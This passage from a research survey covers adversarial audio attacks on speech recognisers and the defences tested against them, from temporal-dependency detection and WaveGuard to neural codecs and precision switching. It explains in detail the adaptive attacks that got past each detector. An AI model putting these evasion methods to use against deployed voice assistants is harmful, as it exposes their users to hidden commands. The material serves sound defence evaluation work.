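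The experiments covered Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, and used wav2vec2-large, two Whisper models and MMS-1B, a large multilingual recogniser. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, at an SNR of at least 27 dB. The effect persisted after up to 1,000 hours of fine-tuning. When Nafez and colleagues included adversarial examples made on the public model in the fine-tuning and added other safeguards, the word error rate under attack fell to 27.8%.

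These results make the old guess about iFlytek and Kaldi more plausible, although CommanderSong was a targeted attack. Targeted examples can also transfer between differently fine-tuned versions of a model, at least in English. Olivier and colleagues tested four versions of Wav2Vec2 Base, fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights on between 1 and 960 hours of transcribed speech. Targeted examples made on one version had a word-level success rate of 18% to 60% on another.

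## Defences tested against these attacks

Weak random noise can break Carlini and Wagner's examples without changing how DeepSpeech transcribes ordinary speech. Defenders can therefore alter every recording before recognition, hoping to destroy any perturbation and recover the speaker's words. They can also transcribe a recording before and after altering it, and flag it if the transcripts disagree.

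An attacker who knows how a defence changes the audio can include that change in the optimisation, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2018 with random noise and MP3 compression. Few details of a defence's evaluation matter more than whether anyone has tried an adaptive attack and how competently they did it.

### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

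Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed a detector that doesn't alter the audio. It transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and compares the result with the same length of text from the start of the full transcript. For ordinary speech, the two nearly match. A targeted perturbation is tuned to the complete recording, and half of it usually doesn't produce half of the target phrase.

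One of their clips shows how this works when the detector cuts the recording in the middle.

| | Ordinary recording | Attacked recording |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | "then good bye said the rats and they went home" | "this is an adversarial example" |
| First half transcribed alone | "then good bye said the raps" | "thes on adequate" |
| Same number of words from the full transcript | "then good bye said the rats" | "this is an" |
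| Words that differ | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Any threshold between 17% and 100% would separate these two recordings. Yang and colleagues measured performance over many clips and thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked clip scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, the AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. Using the first four-fifths of each recording and counting characters instead of words raised the LibriSpeech AUC to 0.969.

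They also tried three adaptive attacks. One perturbed only the first half of the recording and succeeded on 2% of clips. Another attacked the two halves separately and joined them, which also failed. Halves transcribed separately as "this is an" and "adversarial example" became "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift" when joined. DeepSpeech's recurrent layer ran in both directions at the time, so each half changed how the network transcribed the other.

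The third attack, more promising, added the CTC loss for the whole recording to the loss for its first part, so that both would match the target. When attacker and detector both cut the recording in the middle, the AUC fell to 0.607 for words and 0.518 for characters, close to guessing. But when the detector cut at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through, the AUC recovered to 0.889. Training the attack on random cuts as well lowered it only to 0.873. Yang and colleagues concluded that their method resisted adaptive attacks, and *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) called it "simple and highly effective" against traditional attacks.

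Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, suspected a mistake because the earlier adaptive attack had no limit on loudness and should always have succeeded eventually, if only by drowning out the speech. Their own attack used nearly the same loss, applied to the first quarter, half and three-quarters of the recording at once. It lowered the loudness cap only after fooling both DeepSpeech and the detector.

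The attack takes the target for each shortened recording from the attacker's phrase. If the first half currently gives a 12-letter transcript, the attack pushes it towards the first 12 letters of that phrase. Using the start of the current full transcript instead could make the two parts of the loss conflict, because that transcript may still be wrong.

This attack produced the target phrase and fooled the randomised detector every time. The perturbation's median peak rose from 41 to 46 sample units, an increase of 1 dB. The random cut gave no protection, because a perturbation that worked at three fixed cuts also worked at the cuts between them. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the earlier attack had failed because of how it lowered the cap, but they couldn't check this without its source code.

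The AUC of 0.936 was a fair measure of detection on the original test clips, but the attack used to make those clips did not need to control how DeepSpeech would transcribe half a recording. A detection rate measured on one set of examples may not hold for the next, because an attacker can change how they are made. A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence works either, since the attack itself may be flawed.

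### WaveGuard

Yang and colleagues also tested whether altering the audio could recover the speaker's words. On LibriSpeech, rounding every sample to the nearest multiple of 256 cut the word error rate under attack from 102.8% to 29.1%. On Common Voice, rounding cut the rate only from 95.9% to 70.7%, and it raised the error rate on unattacked speech from 27.5% to 42.9%. Adaptive attacks on rounding, smoothing and resampling succeeded on 90% to 100% of clips.

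Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, used similar changes for detection. Their system transcribes the recording before and after a transformation and flags it if the character error rate between the transcripts exceeds a threshold. They tested five transformations:

- Resampling reduces the recording from 16,000 to 6,000 samples a second and interpolates back.
- Quantisation rounds each sample to 6 bits.
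- Filtering weakens the lowest and highest frequencies.
- Mel inversion reduces the sound to 80 frequency bands, discards the phase and estimates a new waveform.
- Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond window as a filter that imitates the vocal tract, and rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through it.

The table gives the detection accuracy against attacks that ignored the defence. The attacks used 100 Common Voice clips.

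| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech | Universal perturbation, DeepSpeech | Qin and colleagues' masked attack, Lingvo | Qin and colleagues' room attack, Lingvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantisation | 98.5% | 88% | 99% | 95% |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| LPC | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

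The universal perturbation was hardest to detect because it garbles the original words instead of replacing them with a different phrase. Training an attack to work in simulated rooms gave it little protection against detection, though the phrase sometimes partly survived. After quantisation, "hey google cancel my medical appointment" became "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment", which is different enough for the defence to detect the attack.

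The accuracy figures don't show how often a detector would wrongly flag ordinary users' recordings. If one recording in 10,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary recordings, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every attack. Hussain and colleagues therefore stress that a voice assistant needs an extremely low false alarm rate.

Their adaptive attack on DeepSpeech minimised the sum of two CTC losses, one for the altered recording x + δ and one for its transformed version g(x + δ). The straight-through estimator that Carlini and Wagner had used for MP3 compression was enough for quantisation and filtering, but the other three transformations needed differentiable versions. The table shows how loud the perturbation had to be to bring the detector's AUC below 0.5.

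| Transformation | Mean peak, sample units | Relative loudness | Increase over no defence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81 | −45.3 dB | | |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 1.2 dB | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 215 | −36.7 dB | 8.6 dB | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 342 | −32.7 dB | 12.6 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 28.6 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 30.2 dB | 0.48 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the transformation typically changed the transcripts of attacked clips less than those of ordinary ones. LPC and mel inversion withstood much stronger attacks than the rest. With the perturbation capped at 500 units, their AUCs were still 0.94 and 0.97, and breaking them took perturbation peaks roughly 27 and 30 times as high as on the undefended recogniser. Hussain and colleagues suggest that speech may be easier to defend this way than images, because a targeted attacker has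 to get a whole sequence of letters right, rather than a single label, both before and after the transformation.

These increases depend on how good the attack is, as the results for quantisation show. Yang and colleagues' adaptive attack used only perturbations that were multiples of the 256-unit rounding step, and reached −9.5 dB on Common Voice. Hussain and colleagues defeated coarser, 6-bit rounding with a perturbation 27 dB quieter. If the 6-bit levels are evenly spaced, they are 1,024 units apart, but an attacker doesn't have to move a sample by a whole step. Adding 150 to a sample at 400, for example, makes it round to 1,024 instead of 0. A better attack might likewise reduce the 30 dB for mel inversion.

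### Noise, vocoders and a transformer

Żelasko and colleagues compared defences on a DeepSpeech 2 model and a transformer called Espresso, using 100 LibriSpeech clips. One defence, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to the recording before recognition and works better if the recogniser was trained on noisy speech. Another reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram and regenerates the sound with WaveGAN, a neural vocoder.

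Both models were attacked with a seven-step gradient attack, meant only to make the transcript wrong, and with Qin and colleagues' masked attack, meant to make the model output a chosen phrase. The table gives word error rates. The seven-step attack's limit of 0.001 equals about 33 sample units.

| Recogniser and defence | No attack | Seven-step attack, limit 0.001 | Masked attack, against the speaker's words | Masked attack, against the target |
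|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, no defence | 10.9% | 46.4% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| Added noise | 20.9% | 31.3% | 98.8% | 80.1% |
| Added noise, also in training | 14.7% | 32.3% | 97.0% | 86.7% |
| Vocoder | 14.1% | 16.0% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| Transformer, no defence | 4.4% | 7.9% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Added noise | 11.9% | 11.7% | 103.0% | 24.7% |
| Added noise, also in training | 5.6% | 6.6% | 98.7% | 26.4% |
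| Vocoder | 5.3% | 6.1% | 37.4% | 100.1% |

The transformer resisted weak attacks much better than DeepSpeech 2, but the masked attack controlled both almost equally well. Even the results for weak attacks may overstate the transformer's resistance. At a limit of 0.01, the seven-step attack gave it an error rate of 22.6%, while a single gradient step gave 65.3%. Seven steps should do at least as much damage as one, so the lower figure probably reflects a poor attack. The 22.6% figure also depended on label smoothing, a training technique that stops the network from becoming too certain of its answers. Without it, the seven-step attack caused an error rate of 58.6%.

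Adding noise to DeepSpeech 2's input kept most of the attacker's phrase out of the transcript, but it didn't restore the speaker's words. It also raised the error rate on ordinary speech from 10.9% to 20.9%. Training on noisy speech reduced this increase to about four percentage points. With the transformer, most of the attacker's words still appeared in the transcript despite the noise.

The vocoder blocked the target phrase on both models and recovered roughly half or more of the speaker's words. Adding noise to the transformer's training as well lowered the error rate under the masked attack to 15.8%. These attacks did not account for the vocoder. Żelasko and colleagues then computed gradients through both the vocoder and a noise-trained DeepSpeech 2. The error rate measured against the speaker's words rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, while the rate measured against the target phrase only fell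 from 102.4% to 93.0%. An attacker who knew about the vocoder could therefore corrupt the transcript but not make it match the target phrase.

That second result may not hold against a longer attack. Żelasko and colleagues' settings for DeepSpeech 2 allowed 125 iterations and an initial peak of about 328 sample units. If the joint attack used the same settings, it was much weaker than the one that broke WaveGuard's mel inversion, which ran for 5,000 iterations and needed a peak of 2,461. An attacker can use a vocoder too, as *Beyond Waveform Robustness* does, to build the changes into regenerated speech instead of adding noise that a defence might strip out.

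Adversarial training adds attacked recordings, with their correct transcripts, to the training data. Żelasko and colleagues discuss it but didn't test it. They warn that it needs careful tuning and may not protect against kinds of attack not included in the training. It also takes a lot of computation, since the defender has to keep generating new adversarial examples for a large collection of speech.

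### Purification by compression and diffusion

More recent defences, known as adversarial purification, use generative models to rebuild the input. A diffusion model, for example, can add enough random noise to mask a perturbation, then remove the noise step by step to produce something close to natural data. Much of the careful testing of these defences has used images.

In the workshop paper *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers protected by compression. They used several adaptive attacks, including one that replaced the compressor with a similar neural network when computing gradients. The results for a compressor called Hyperprior show why testing a defence with one attack isn't enough. When each pixel could change by up to 4 of 255 brightness steps, the attack using Hyperprior's own gradients left 78.8% of images correctly classified, about the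 same as with no attack. Using the replacement network's gradients reduced this to 1%. Hyperprior had only hidden the useful gradients, a problem known as gradient masking.

Compressors that fill in realistic detail were harder to beat. For one called CRDR, Räber and colleagues could turn the realism up or down.

| Attack on CRDR, up to 4 of 255 steps | Accuracy, low realism | Accuracy, high realism |
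|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 iterations | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 400 iterations | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Räber and colleagues argue that realistic images suit the classifier better and that the invented detail helps cover the perturbation. The realistic version started with higher accuracy and kept a larger share of it after 400 iterations, 31% compared with 17% for the other version. The protection is partial, since doubling the allowed change to 8 steps left the realistic version with only 6.5%.

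Diffusion models produce realistic images too, but they are slow. One diffusion defence took over an hour to process 100 images, while CRDR took 1.5 seconds. An attacker has to run the defence at every iteration, so slowness alone can make it look strong. The diffusion defence's designers had tested it with an attack that broke an earlier diffusion defence, rather than designing a new one for it. In a small test, Räber and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to about 20% with changes of up to 8 steps.

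Wu, Wang and colleagues applied diffusion purification to sound in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023). We can't predict how well such a defence would protect a speech recogniser from the results for diffusion purification on images, but those results show that ten attack iterations are too few to test it.

### Neural audio codecs

A neural audio codec compresses speech with a trained network. Its encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers and replaces the list with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. A second codebook encodes the remaining error, a third encodes the error left after that, and so on. Using fewer codebooks removes more of the perturbation but also more of the speech.

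In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested three neural codecs against untargeted attacks on the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. When the attacker ignored the codec, an attack with a perturbation limit of 0.001 raised Whisper's word error rate from 5.3% to 38.5%. The neural codecs brought it down to between 8.9% and 11.1%, while the conventional formats MP3 and Opus left it at 19% to 20%. An intermediate number of codebooks often worked best.

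The first adaptive attack used a straight-through estimator, averaged over slightly noisy copies of the recording. At a limit of 0.005, Whisper's error rate under this attack was only about 7% with each codec, compared with 76.8% under an ordinary attack with no codec. The codecs appeared safer against this attacker than against one who ignored them. This result must overstate their strength, because an attacker who knows about the codecs can always use the simpler attack.

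The straight-through estimator worked badly because it ignores how the codec chooses codebook entries. With a codebook of two entries, 0 and 1, encoder outputs of 0.40 and 0.45 both become 0, so the true gradient is zero. The estimator treats the codec's output as if it had moved by 0.05, which does not indicate how close the value is to switching entries.

The stronger attack, SoftVQ-PGD, uses a weighted average of all the entries while it searches. Each entry e has a weight proportional to exp(−(r − e)²/τ), where r is the encoder's output. With τ = 1, an output of 0.40 becomes 0.45 and an output of 0.45 becomes 0.475, so the attack gets a usable gradient. The attack gradually lowers τ from 1 to 0.1, which concentrates the weight on the nearest entry. The final test uses the real codec.

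SoftVQ-PGD caused far more errors than the straight-through attack, especially with a small or intermediate number of codebooks, and the advantage of using an intermediate number largely disappeared. Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for τ, so they don't claim to have found the worst case. They also left targeted attacks for later work, so it remains open whether an adaptive attacker could make the recogniser output a chosen phrase despite these codecs.

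### Changing the numerical precision

The least resource-intensive of the recent defences changes the recogniser's numerical precision, not the audio. Neural networks can run with 32-bit numbers (FP32) or in either of two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, which keep fewer digits. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial examples made at one precision often fail at another.

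One of their models combines convolutional and recurrent layers with attention. They trained it in FP32 and made 100 examples with the Carlini and Wagner attack, all of which produced the exact target at that precision. In FP16, 48% of the examples failed to produce it, and in BF16, 77% failed. With one of the three precisions chosen at random each time, 41% failed on average. An attacker would therefore still get the exact phrase in most attempts, and one who can replay the recording could try again after a failure.

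Switching precision barely affected most models on ordinary speech. The exception was the recurrent model trained in FP16, whose word error rate rose from 2.9% in FP16 to 5.8% in BF16.

Pizarro and colleagues also used the effect to build a detector that flags recordings whose transcripts differ between precisions. Against non-adaptive attacks, its AUC was 0.91 to 0.98 on the recurrent model and on a CTC model based on wav2vec 2.0, but only 0.75 to 0.86 on Whisper and another transformer. On the same examples, temporal dependency had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.83 on the recurrent model and 0.91 to 0.96 on Whisper, but it couldn't handle recordings of one or two words.

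Their adaptive attack averaged the loss over all three precisions and succeeded every time. On German speech and the CTC model, it reduced the detector's AUC to 0.47 or 0.48. The perturbation was only slightly larger, with a segmental SNR (the average SNR over short frames) of 17.4 to 18.8 dB, compared with 19.0 to 20.0 dB for the ordinary attack.

A combined detector was harder to evade without loud noise. It also measured how uncertain the recogniser was about each symbol, a technique taken from the earlier method DistriBlock, at all three precisions. The adaptive attack still brought the AUC down to around 0.5, but the segmental SNR fell to between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, so the noise was nearly as strong as the speech or slightly stronger. The adaptive attacks ran for 1,000 iterations, a quarter as many as the ordinary ones, so a longer search might find quieter examples. Pizarro and colleagues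 expect people to notice noise this loud, but that only helps if somebody listens to the recording before a system acts on the transcript.
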